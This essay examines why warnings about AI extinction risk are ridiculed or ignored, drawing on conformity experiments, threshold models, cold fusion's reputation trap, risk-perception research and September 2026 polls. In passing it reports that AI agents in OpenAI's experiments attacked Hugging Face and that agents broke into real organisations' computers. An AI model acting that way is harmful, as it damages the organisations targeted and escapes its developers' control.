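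The students also had only a few minutes to make sense of a puzzling cloud of smoke among strangers. People have had decades to discuss machine intelligence, and they can read about it, question experts and change their minds in private. Some of the calm around them comes from researchers who have examined the arguments and rejected them, which is much better evidence than the calm of an actor filling in a questionnaire. The smoke experiment is a poor guide to those researchers, but a better one to people who have never looked into the subject and are calm because everyone else is. An observer can't easily tell the two groups apart, and anyone who counts both as informed will be too confident that the warnings are wrong.

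A long debate makes silence more likely in another way, because the embarrassment can last longer. A student who ran out of the room for nothing would have looked silly for an afternoon in front of two people he never had to see again, but a young researcher known for a strange belief will meet the same colleagues for thirty years, and some of them will decide whether to hire her.

Still, fear of embarrassment doesn't stop everyone. By September 2026, Anthropic employees were saying publicly that AI could kill everybody. We need to explain why some people speak and others don't, and how much mockery has to do with it.

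### Watching someone else get laughed at

Most people who hear a joke about AI doom are bystanders. In two experiments published in 2000, the Canadian psychologists Leslie Janes and James Olson tested how ridicule affects bystanders, and they called the effect "jeer pressure".

In the first experiment in Janes and Olson's *Is It You or Is It Me?* (2010), participants watched eight minutes of a stand-up comedian. One group heard him make fun of another man, who had tried to join a lonely hearts club and been told that its members weren't that desperate. A second group heard him tell the same jokes about himself. A third heard jokes with no target.

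The participants then rated how funny some cartoons were, on sheets that already showed scores from "previous participants", supposedly to save paper. The psychologists had invented these scores and given the lowest to the best cartoons. People who had watched the comedian ridicule someone else gave ratings closer to the false scores than people in the other two groups did.

People who had watched another man being ridiculed also played a ring-toss game more defensively. Someone who isn't very afraid of failing tends to stand at a moderate distance from the peg. Those who had watched the ridicule more often stood very close, where they could hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing.

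The second experiment used a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre, in which the instructor made mistakes and either he or his assistant made fun of them. When the assistant did it, viewers again conformed more and played more cautiously. They were also quicker to recognise words such as "humiliated" and "mocked" on a screen, which suggests that they were thinking about rejection. Janes and Olson found that these thoughts statistically accounted for the cautious play but not for the conformity. They suggest that people conformed because they didn't want to stand out, which isn't quite the same as fearing rejection.

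Nobody in these experiments was at any risk, since the comedian was on tape and they never expected to meet him, so real mockery at work could well have a stronger effect. On the other hand, agreeing with a stranger's score for a cartoon has no consequences, and people may be much less willing to hide a belief that they think matters. Ridicule also didn't affect how many unusual uses for a brick people thought of in either experiment.

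If the result carries over to AI, mocking one person who warns about it may mainly affect the people listening. The target has already spoken and may be used to the jokes, but a student in the audience learns what happens to people who give such warnings. The participants also moved towards whatever they thought the majority believed, even though the majority was invented and judged the cartoons poorly. They would presumably have moved towards worry if they had been among worried people.

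### Guessing what everyone else believes

People can only conform to what they think others believe, and they can be badly wrong about it. In spring 2021, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of the country supported each of four climate policies (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, 2022). They compared these estimates with polls from the same year that described the policies in the same words.

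About 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax that would lower other taxes by the same amount, but people guessed on average that 37% did. For building wind and solar plants on public land, real support was 80% and the average guess was 43%. Roughly 80% to 90% of people guessed too low on each question. People in every state underestimated support, and education made little difference, since people with a doctorate were off by 27 points on average and people who had never finished high school by 28.

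Some of this gap may come from the way people answer questions about percentages. Many guesses were close to 50%, a natural answer for someone who has no idea. But hedging towards the middle would not by itself have pulled the averages below 50%, and they were well below it, so people did think that supporters were a minority.

Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people who underestimate others' concern about the climate are less willing to discuss it, but they didn't measure whether the mistake kept anyone quiet. In a summary by Princeton University (2022), Sparkman says people think, "I support this but I think other people don't", and conclude that little can be done. That seems likely, but his survey measured only people's estimates of others' support.

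Beliefs about public opinion can also be out of date. Sparkman and colleagues describe research in which these beliefs lagged decades behind actual opinion, especially when opinion had changed recently and laws had not. Something similar may have happened in AI, where Hinton and Bengio publicly changed their minds in 2023. A researcher who learned in 2015 that serious people laugh at this subject might still believe it long after many of them had stopped.

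Someone who follows the news could easily make the opposite mistake and think that nearly all AI researchers are terrified, because frightening warnings get a lot of press. To detect either mistake, a poll would have to ask researchers both how worried they are and what share of their colleagues they think are worried. A poll that asks only the first question can't detect pluralistic ignorance, so it can't show that the field is secretly worried or secretly unworried.

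### A hundred people waiting for each other

A small difference in courage can decide whether a whole group speaks or stays silent. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a model in which each person has a threshold, which here means the number of others who must speak before that person will.

Suppose 100 people all privately think that AI is dangerous, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must say so before they will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, then the person with threshold 1. Two people have now spoken, so the person with threshold 2 speaks as well, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

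If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to have spoken. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but it cuts the number of speakers from 100 to one.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or less. Once n people have spoken, F(n) people are willing to speak, so the process stops when F(n) = n. In the first group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, F(2) = 3 and so on, so it doesn't stop until 100 people have spoken. In the second group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so it stops after one person has spoken.

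Ridicule can be added to the model as extra discomfort. Suppose that speaking first causes a person 100 units of discomfort, and that this falls by one unit for each person who has already spoken, because people feel safer when others have spoken. The boldest person will tolerate 100 units in order to speak, the next 99, and so on down to 1. Each person speaks once the discomfort is no more than they will tolerate, which produces exactly the thresholds from 0 to 99. If jokes then add one unit to everybody's discomfort, speaking first causes 101 units, which is more than even the boldest person will tolerate, so nobody speaks, even though nobody's opinion of AI has changed. If the jokes bother only the second-boldest person, the result is again a lone speaker.

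These examples are very fragile, because each person depends on exactly one other. In real groups, thresholds are less evenly spread. Suppose five of the hundred will speak however much people laugh at them, and the other 95 have thresholds from 1 to 95. If jokes raise all of those 95 thresholds by one, everyone still ends up speaking. The five start, four more join them, then another four, and so on. So a handful of people who don't mind looking ridiculous can matter a great deal. Unfortunately, brave people and cranks share this trait, and the model doesn't distinguish between them.

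The model also leaves out the quality of arguments, because people in it respond only to how many others have spoken. Its narrower use is to show that the number of people who speak can be a poor measure of how many agree. Someone who speaks alone may have many silent supporters or none, and a large group of speakers may include many who joined in because it had become safe or because staying quiet had begun to look odd.

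The same arithmetic applies to sceptics in a worried community, such as a hundred people at an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe. The first person to say that the danger is exaggerated might seem callous or ignorant, or seem to be calling everyone's job pointless. If that risk is even slightly too much for the boldest sceptic, nobody will speak up and a visitor will hear no doubts. Samuel Marks says that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. This may be because people grow more worried as they become better informed, but worried people may also be more likely to stay and be promoted. An unworried junior employee who hears this claim from senior colleagues has one more reason to keep quiet.

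### The reputation trap

In a profession, silence can last for decades because people's careers depend on what their colleagues think of them. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, calls a topic a reputation trap when it is so stigmatised that scientists lose standing by taking it seriously, and evidence on it goes unexamined as a result. His main example in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) is cold fusion.

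In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop, using a palladium electrode in heavy water. Physicists had thought fusion, which powers the Sun, needed enormous temperatures. If the chemists were right, the world would have a cheap source of clean energy. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result, but most failed, and within months the subject was disreputable.

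Price accepts that scientists should be very cautious about a claim like cold fusion, but he objects to how they treated later reports of success. A failure to repeat an experiment is always provisional, so those reports should have interested people. Instead, he says, scientists ignored them because they considered cold fusion pseudoscience, and they considered it pseudoscience because attempts to repeat the experiment in 1989 had failed. Anyone who looked at the new reports with an open mind risked being thought disreputable too.

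*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes what happened to the physicist Rob Duncan after he examined the field for the television programme *60 Minutes*. On the phone, a professor who was angry about the programme refused to go through the data with Duncan and called people like him "charlatans". Price had a milder experience. A physicist on the committee for a collection of Australian science writing vetoed his essay on the subject, which an editor had wanted to include.

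The trap can also damage the people inside it. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides of the cold fusion dispute, went to a seminar in Rome in 1993 where one of them presented new results in favour of it. He wrote that the senior professors listened politely and seemed only sad that such a good scientist was still obsessed. Goodstein also noticed that believers had nearly stopped criticising each other, because they felt under siege and didn't want to give outsiders more ammunition. "In these circumstances, crackpots flourish", he wrote, in an essay that Messinger and colleagues quote. By discouraging criticism within the field, ridicule had made the field easier to ridicule. People who warn about AI could likewise let a bad argument pass because it comes from an ally.

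### What the stigma saves

The biologist Jerry Coyne rejected Price's account in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. He thinks scientists dismissed cold fusion because it repeatedly failed when they rushed to test it, and because nobody had detected the gamma rays it should produce. He also doubts that concern for reputation could keep a real discovery hidden, since whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize. He adds that for every neglected Galileo there are "a gazillion" cranks who think they are Galileo.

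The Nobel Prize is a weaker incentive than Coyne suggests, because it goes only to people who succeed. To work on cold fusion, a young physicist who thinks it has a 2% chance of being real would have to accept a 98% chance of damaging her career for nothing. But Coyne is right about the cranks. One of his readers added that funding bodies always have more ideas than they can fund and have to consider how likely each idea is to work.

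Checking a disreputable idea can take a lot of work. After 2014, Google funded about 12 projects with some 30 researchers to look at cold fusion again, and in 2019 the researchers reported that they had found no evidence for it. If one disreputable idea in 200 were right and each took as much effort to check, checking all 200 would occupy 6,000 researchers. Stigma is a crude way to avoid most of that work, but it takes almost no effort. Price agrees that reputation traps are usually useful. He objects to them only where wrongly dismissing an idea would do great harm, an argument about the burden of proof that he develops in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023).

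Price's own record shows how hard it is to judge stigmatised claims better than people who simply dismiss them. In 2011 he made a bet with a physicist friend about two surprising claims from Italy. A team of respected scientists seemed to have measured particles travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer with a chequered past, said that he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend trusted the respected team more, while Price thought that Rossi's claim conflicted less with known physics. The team's result turned out to come from a badly connected cable. In 2015 Price wrote hopefully about Rossi's progress, but by 2019 he had conceded that Rossi hadn't delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty. Ignoring Rossi because of his reputation would have saved a good deal of time, though reputation was not a reliable guide to the other team's result.

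Google's researchers found no cold fusion, yet their involvement made the subject more respectable. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two projects in the area, and the description of one mentioned Google's interest. An American government agency followed with about $10 million for eight more, while acknowledging that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. Price isn't a neutral historian, because he now hopes to help build a new science out of this work. But even by his account, Google's name did more for cold fusion's standing than any new result. If a subject can become respectable without evidence, then a lack of respectability is only weak evidence against it.

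### What AI researchers remember

Price became interested in reputation because of his work on existential risk. In 2012, while planning the Cambridge centre, he told the astronomer Martin Rees that people regarded some of its subjects as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered. They decided to lend these subjects some of Cambridge's reputation until somebody had found out which deserved attention. Five years later, the centre held a workshop at which researchers in several controversial fields, including AI risk, described how their reputations had suffered. The organisers had invited them as "mavericks", so they were not a typical sample.

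Demis Hassabis seems to have felt the same embarrassment when he paused on stage before saying "AGI". Listeners can learn from such hesitation. In *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, Schaumberg and Skowronek (2024) studied people who saw someone express shame about a behaviour, and argue that these observers learn from the shame what others do and approve of. If so, a researcher who begins with "I know this sounds crazy" may be teaching the audience that the warning sounds crazy.

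The people who told Stuart Russell it was best not to mention the problem come closest to deliberate silence. He didn't say how many there were or what they feared. They may have feared ridicule, but they may equally have feared that talk of disaster would frighten their research funders. The strangers who changed the subject when David Krueger raised the problem may have been hiding their worry, or they may not have been worried.

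Yoshua Bengio, the most prominent researcher to have explained why he disregarded the dangers of AI, blamed pride. A person can be too proud to see a danger even when nobody is laughing. Mockery may still make warnings easier to dismiss, because someone who would rather not believe a warning will be glad to hear that clever people find it funny.

Researchers could try to distinguish fear of ridicule from pride by asking AI scientists the same questions twice, once anonymously and once in front of their colleagues. If scientists are hiding their worry for fear of ridicule, they should report more of it anonymously. If pride keeps them from worrying in the first place, their answers should be much the same both times.

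## How do people judge the dangers of a new technology?

Few people work in AI research, where ridicule from colleagues could hurt their careers, but nearly everyone hears about AI and forms an opinion of how dangerous it is. Since the late 1960s, researchers have studied how people judge the dangers of technologies, mostly nuclear power, chemicals and others that worried people at the time. Some study which qualities make a danger frightening, others how news of a danger spreads, and others why people who hear the same news disagree.

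### How much danger people accept

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much danger society accepts in exchange for a benefit, using public statistics rather than surveys. For activities such as driving, skiing and flying, he compared the deaths per hour of taking part with the money people spent on the activity or earned from it. He concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accept about eight times the danger for twice the benefit. He also estimated that they accept about a thousand times more danger from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from something others impose on them.

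Starr's method assumes that people have agreed to the risks they live with. But a driver in 1969 may not have known how dangerous the car was, or may have had no other way to get to work. Starr counted only deaths, though he conceded that a fuller study would include injuries and other harms. His method also can't assess a machine that doesn't exist yet, because there are no accident statistics for it.

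In a study published in 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The members rated the risks and benefits and said what level of risk would be acceptable. They also scored each item on nine qualities, such as whether people face the danger by choice, whether it is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly.

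The participants thought most of the risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits. So they didn't think society had reached the acceptable balance between the two that Starr's method assumes. But they were willing to accept higher levels of risk from more beneficial activities, as Starr had argued.

### Dread and the unknown

The scores for the nine qualities tended to rise and fall together. If people who call a danger uncontrollable nearly always call it fatal and catastrophic too, one number can stand for all three answers. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups of answers, and it reduced the nine qualities to two dimensions. Later work with 81 hazards and 18 qualities gave a similar result, which Slovic summarised in *Science* in 1987:

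- "Dread" covers dangers that people consider uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair to those who bear them.
- "Unknown" covers dangers that people consider new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science.

Slovic plotted the hazards on a map whose axes were dread and unfamiliarity. Bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but not dreadful, and nuclear reactor accidents scored near the top on both. In general, the more people dreaded something, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm because it explains perceived risk using measurable qualities of a hazard.

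Experts and laypeople disagreed most sharply about nuclear power. Members of the League and a group of students each ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items. A small group of professional risk assessors ranked it 20th and put motor vehicles first, and their ranking closely followed the estimated number of deaths each year. The experts gave nuclear power much the same scores as the other groups did for the nine qualities, including how dreadful it seemed, but the groups differed about whether those qualities made it risky.

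The dread may be partly reasonable, because average yearly deaths don't show how many people could die at once. Suppose a power plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 100,000 people. That averages ten deaths a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills ten people every year. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, point out that technical assessments usually multiply probability by harm, and so assume that society should be indifferent between the two. Many people aren't indifferent. A town can recover from ten deaths a year but not from losing everybody at once, and the difference is larger still if the accident would kill all of humanity.

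Critics of the psychometric paradigm, such as the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, object that it explains average ratings much better than individual ones. If half of a group scores a hazard 1 for dread and the other half scores it 7, the average is 4, a score that nobody gave. Slovic's map can therefore explain why people in general fear reactors more than bicycles, but it is much worse at explaining why one person fears reactors and her neighbour doesn't. The two dimensions may also be partly circular, because asking people whether they dread something is close to asking whether they think it is dangerous. A high score for dread may be a result of perceived risk as much as a cause.

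### Two places on the map

The danger described in warnings about superintelligence has nearly every quality that made nuclear power frightening. People could not opt out of it or control it, it could kill everyone, it is new, and even the people who study it understand it poorly. Based on Slovic's map alone, we would expect the idea to terrify people, but many laugh at it.

One likely reason is that Slovic's participants already knew that nuclear reactors were real. Someone who hears about superintelligence has to decide first whether it could exist, and may reject it as absurd before its frightening qualities matter. Similarly, people can agree that a vampire would be deadly and uncontrollable without being afraid of one, because they don't believe vampires exist.

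People who hear these warnings may also be thinking of a chatbot rather than a superintelligence. A chatbot that suggests recipes is familiar, people choose to use it, and they can see most of its mistakes, so it probably belongs nearer to the microwave oven than to the reactor. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) argue in *Are the robots taking over?* that people who think well of AI usually have specific uses in mind, such as healthcare or scientific research, and that opinions depend partly on whether people are considering a particular use or AI in general. They propose this without presenting new data. Researchers could test it by asking people to score a chatbot and a superintelligence separately on Slovic's qualities. If people who laugh at the warnings give both similar scores, they are probably judging the superintelligence by the chatbot.

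### How a danger grows or shrinks as the news travels

The psychometric studies measured opinions at one moment, but people usually learn about a technology's dangers from others, who heard about them from someone else. Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes have enormous consequences. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation released would probably kill nobody, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant and led to stricter rules and more opposition to nuclear power around the world.

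Their explanation, social amplification of risk, is that media, institutions and groups enlarge or shrink a risk as news of it passes through them. They borrowed the idea from communications engineering, in which a signal goes from a source through several transmitters to a receiver, and each transmitter can strengthen or weaken it. In simplified form, the process has five stages:

1. An accident happens, or someone reports a danger.
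2. "Stations" such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on the news. Each leaves some of it out, stresses other parts and may add symbols, such as a mushroom cloud.
3. People interpret what reaches them, using mental shortcuts, their own values and the reactions of people around them.
4. They respond, perhaps by protesting, by avoiding a product or by taking no notice.
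5. Their responses have effects of their own, which become news in turn.

The later effects of an event can reach people who had nothing to do with it. In the 1980s Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination. Rival French cheesemakers celebrated at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter. Similarly, one AI company's accident could drive away its competitors' customers.

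People also react to what an event seems to reveal about the future, which Kasperson and colleagues call its signal value. A train crash may kill many people but cause little public alarm, because people understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people take it as a sign that nobody is in control. The researchers listed other events likely to cause alarm, such as an official resigning for reasons of conscience, which leads people to infer that managers are hiding something, or waste turning up outside the site meant to hold it, which leads them to infer that managers have lost control.

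They were writing in 1988, but both examples resemble events of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and during OpenAI's own experiments, its agents attacked Hugging Face. The list also includes scientific disputes, from which people infer that the experts don't understand the hazard. The long public quarrel over AI could frighten people in this way even if the more reassuring side had the better arguments.

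### Ridicule as a way of shrinking a risk

News of a danger can also lose force as it spreads, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are smoking, driving without a seat belt, and radon, a radioactive gas that collects inside houses. Experts had documented these hazards well, yet the public took relatively little interest in them. The researchers consider attenuation indispensable because nobody could function while worrying about every known danger, but they warn that people may respond too weakly to a serious one.

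Experts can also understate a danger before anyone else hears about it. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a pesticide also used in leaded petrol. The public was very worried about food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew petrol fumes were a significant source of exposure. Politicians and journalists therefore heard about the cancer risk from food and water, but not about the risk from the air.

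Ridicule could weaken a warning at several stages, though Kasperson and colleagues don't discuss it. An editor who illustrates an article about AI risk with a picture of the Terminator adds a symbol that readers may remember longer than the argument. The researchers suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to change a message. A friend who then jokes about the article shows everyone present how the group regards the subject. If people have come to laugh at the person who gave the warning, they may discount what that person says next.

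But a joke about a warning also repeats it. Kasperson and colleagues suggested that a large volume of information can make a danger seem greater regardless of its content, because repetition keeps the subject in people's minds. A million posts mocking killer robots might therefore leave the public more worried about robots. Repeated stories also distract people from other problems, and researchers in Zurich have tested whether warnings about extinction distract them from AI's more immediate harms.

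Ridicule could either raise or lower public concern about a risk, and the theory of social amplification doesn't predict when it will do which. The main criticism of the theory is that almost any outcome fits it, since a rise in concern can be called amplification and a fall can be called attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and saying that only time would tell whether a full theory could predict how the public would respond to a new risk.

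The word "amplification" also suggests that there is a true signal to enlarge or shrink. Kasperson and colleagues deny that one can separate a "true" risk from a "distorted" one, yet they set out to explain strong reactions to "relatively minor" risks, and they rely on experts to say which risks are minor. That was reasonable for Three Mile Island, because physicists could estimate the radiation dose and the likely deaths. There is no agreed estimate of the danger from superintelligence, so the theory can't be used to tell whether a joke that weakens an AI warning has reduced an exaggerated fear or hidden a real danger.

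### The same facts and different values

Neither approach explains well why two people who read the same article come away with opposite opinions. In 1982 the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the kind of society they favour. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, turned this into a research programme called cultural cognition. He and his colleagues place people on two scales. One runs from those who favour clear ranks and authority to those who favour equality, and the other from individualists to people who put the community first.

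Their best-known test concerned nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices billionths of a metre in size. Polls had found that few people knew much about it, but those who did were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Many commentators concluded that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan and colleagues, 2008) calls this idea the "familiarity hypothesis".

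They tested it in an experiment with about 1,850 people. Some participants gave their opinion of nanotechnology after learning almost nothing about it, while others first read balanced information about its possible risks and benefits. If the hypothesis were right, the readers should have become more favourable. Instead, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* reports that people with different values held similar opinions when they knew almost nothing, but disagreed after reading the information. Individualists who accepted ranks and authority became more favourable, and people who valued equality and community became more worried. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people in the second group tend to blame commerce and industry for inequality and damage to the environment.

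The experiment also suggested why the polls had been misleading. People with pro-commerce values were more likely to have heard of nanotechnology, and Kahan said that people excited by technology tend to learn about new inventions before others do. He said that anyone who thought familiarity caused their approval was "confusing cause with effect". The same doubt applies to Severin Field's finding that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety also worried least.

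Kahan and his colleagues also found that people reacted less to what a scientific expert knew than to the values the expert seemed to hold. If this applies to AI, a warning from Elon Musk and the same warning from a trade union would convince different people, and some would laugh at whichever messenger they already disliked.

Critics say that cultural cognition comes close to explaining political opinions with other political opinions. To measure individualism, for example, researchers ask whether the government interferes too much in people's lives, and people who say yes are, unsurprisingly, relaxed about a new industry. Sjöberg tested earlier versions of the theory and found that such values explained only a small part of the differences in how people perceive risks.

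The division over nanotechnology also doesn't prove that either side was irrational, because whether benefits "outweigh" risks is partly a question of value. Two people can agree on how much money a technology will make and how many workers it will harm, and still weigh the two differently. An experiment gives better evidence of bias if people's values predict their answers to a factual question, such as how many people a chemical will kill.

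The political sides are also less clearly divided on AI than they were on nanotechnology. Lennard dismisses talk of apocalypse as a distraction from the harm that rich technology companies are already doing. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful while working for a government that wants the industry to grow. The two seem to have little else in common. Values may therefore be a better guide to the reason someone gives for dismissing the warnings than to whether they dismiss them.

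Koçak and colleagues found that podcast guests disagreed about AI mostly over causes and forecasts, and less over what is good or bad. Kahan's theory could explain these disagreements, because it holds that values influence which facts people believe. If one guest trusts companies and another doesn't, they could disagree about whether engineers will keep control of AI even though both want humanity to survive. The study didn't measure the guests' values, so it can't rule this out.

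### What the public and the experts think of AI

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and three other researchers in Germany applied the psychometric approach to AI. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from modest ones, such as that AI "promotes innovation", to more speculative ones, such as that it "considers humans as a threat". They surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts on AI. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales for how likely each was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall.

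The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky, more useful and better overall than the public did. Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar gap in the United States, where 76% of AI experts but only 24% of adults expected AI to benefit them personally.

Brauner and colleagues also compared how strongly the ratings for risk and benefit were connected with the overall rating. The public gave risk half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it a third. As a rough formula, with w for the weight of risk:

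net value = benefit − w × risk

Suppose the public and the experts both rate some use of AI at 60 for benefit and 60 for risk. The net value is 60 − (1/2 × 60) = 30 for the public and 60 − (1/3 × 60) = 40 for the experts, even though their ratings are identical. If the benefit is only 30, the public turns against the technology once the risk passes 60, while the experts stay in favour until the risk reaches 90. In the actual survey, the experts also rated the risk lower and the benefit higher, which widened the gap.

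The nuclear studies had a similar result. Experts and the public gave nuclear power similar scores for dread, but dread had less influence on the experts' judgments of its overall risk. In both cases, much of the disagreement might remain even if people learned more facts about the technology.

People may not actually make the calculation these weights describe. Brauner and colleagues mention a common finding that people see useful technologies as safe and risky ones as less useful. Someone who simply likes AI may rate it as useful, safe and good, and someone who dislikes it may do the reverse. The weights would then partly reflect a general feeling about AI that people had before weighing any risks and benefits.

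The survey is also a poor guide to opinions about extinction. Someone who gives losing their job the highest risk score cannot give the end of humanity a higher one. The researchers also asked about risk to society, but they left those answers out of the analysis because they were so closely correlated with the answers about personal risk. The experts' results for single statements are shaky too. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 statements, so an average statement received only about 25 expert ratings, compared with about 235 from the public.

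The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026. Its subtitle describes the gap as a challenge to "the societal acceptance of AI". Hilliard and colleagues likewise end with a framework for reducing people's perception of threat, to be used alongside risk management, so that the public can embrace AI with more confidence. Reducing people's fear is sensible if they are more afraid than the danger warrants. A survey of opinions can't establish that, because it measures how far apart the two groups are, not which is closer to the truth. The experts know more about AI, but they have also chosen to work on it. Knowledge also doesn't always reassure people. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI.

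### Where the fear of AI came from

AI's reputation for danger seems to come from experts' public statements, whereas people came to fear nuclear power partly because of bombs and accidents. Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, used the theory of social amplification to study tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018. They found that people associated the risk of AI mostly with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. No disaster had happened that could explain it, so they traced it to the experts' statements.

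The date fits Musk's remark about the demon, which he made in October 2014, a few months after Bostrom's book came out. Neither Musk nor Stephen Hawking, who also warned about AI that year, was an AI researcher, so "experts" has to include famous people from other fields. The Twitter data also can't show how many people believed the warnings. Someone who posted a joke about Musk and his holy water was also connecting AI with the end of the world, and may have spread the idea while making fun of it.

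The alarm also had practical effects of the kind that Kasperson and colleagues describe, including new institutes and companies. Musk helped set up OpenAI at the end of 2015, a little over a year after comparing AI to a demon. If advanced AI is as dangerous as he said, fear of it may have increased the danger by adding another company to the race to build it. The Three Mile Island accident had a smaller effect of the same sort, because operators afterward shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

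Most of what people saw about AI in those years was not frightening. In a 2024 study, Andreas Schwarz and Janina Unselt examined YouTube videos about AI from 2018, when public interest peaked for a time. They looked at how threatening to society each video made AI seem, and at society's ability to deal with the threat (efficacy). The videos fell into four frames, which they named "balanced", "high-efficacy", "high-threat" and "no-threat". The balanced and no-threat frames were the most common, and both were mostly positive or neutral about AI. Schwarz and Unselt thought such videos told viewers too little about the risks and about what society should do.

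This is compatible with Neri and Cozman's finding that people who discussed the dangers of AI on Twitter mostly had existential risk in mind. A typical video about AI might still hardly mention danger, and a viewer used to cheerful videos would then find a sudden warning about extinction very strange.

People may also be more likely to ridicule a warning when they feel unable to act on it. According to a well-known theory of how people respond to frightening messages, those who believe they can do something about a threat try to reduce it, while those who feel helpless try to reduce their fear, for example by denying the threat. Joking about the threat would be an easy way to reduce fear. The theory comes mostly from health research, where frightening messages usually come with advice, such as to stop smoking, but warnings that a superintelligence may kill everyone often come with no advice.

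Neri and Cozman's explanation depended on no disasters having occurred. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations. These incidents seem to have the high signal value that Kasperson and colleagues describe, because they did limited damage but suggested that the developers were not in control. They could make the warnings harder to laugh at. They could also lead people to worry about hacking while still finding talk of extinction silly, which is roughly Newport's position.

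Experts still have influence. Most people know about the break-ins only because companies and researchers described them, and whoever explains an incident also affects whether the public hears it described as a software fault or as a first step towards losing control. Neri and Cozman's data end in 2018, but someone could repeat their analysis for the summer and autumn of 2026. If posts about AI wiping out humanity became much more common after news of the July attack on Hugging Face but before Coxon's resignation in September, then the incidents themselves had begun to frighten people without much help from experts.

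## How many people find the warnings implausible?

In American opinion polls from September 2026, only about a quarter of people dismissed the danger of extinction from AI, while most said that it concerned them or that the risk was at least moderate. These results cast doubt on Wennerberg's conclusion, drawn after an audience laughed at a question about AI and extinction, that hardly anyone outside a small community takes the warnings very seriously. But the number who seem worried depends heavily on how pollsters ask, and very few people rank AI among the country's main problems.

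### The polls of September 2026

From 13 to 15 September, a London firm called Public First asked 2,064 American adults, on behalf of the news organisation Politico, how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Several Anthropic employees had just warned publicly that it might. The full results appear in Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* (roughly, "Americans believe AI may destroy humanity"):

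| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Serious risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |
| Don't know | 15% |

63% saw at least a moderate risk, and 22% thought the risk was very small or zero. Only 7% rejected the idea outright. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk". That is roughly right only if it includes everyone who chose a stronger answer.

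Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports a similar result from a different question. It found that 38% of Americans were very concerned about the possibility of future AI systems threatening human survival, 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults, interviewed from 24 to 27 September.

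Two pollsters asked different questions and found that about the same share of people dismiss the danger, 22% and 25%. But they asked within two weeks of each other, when warnings about AI were all over the news, and people may be less worried when there is less coverage.

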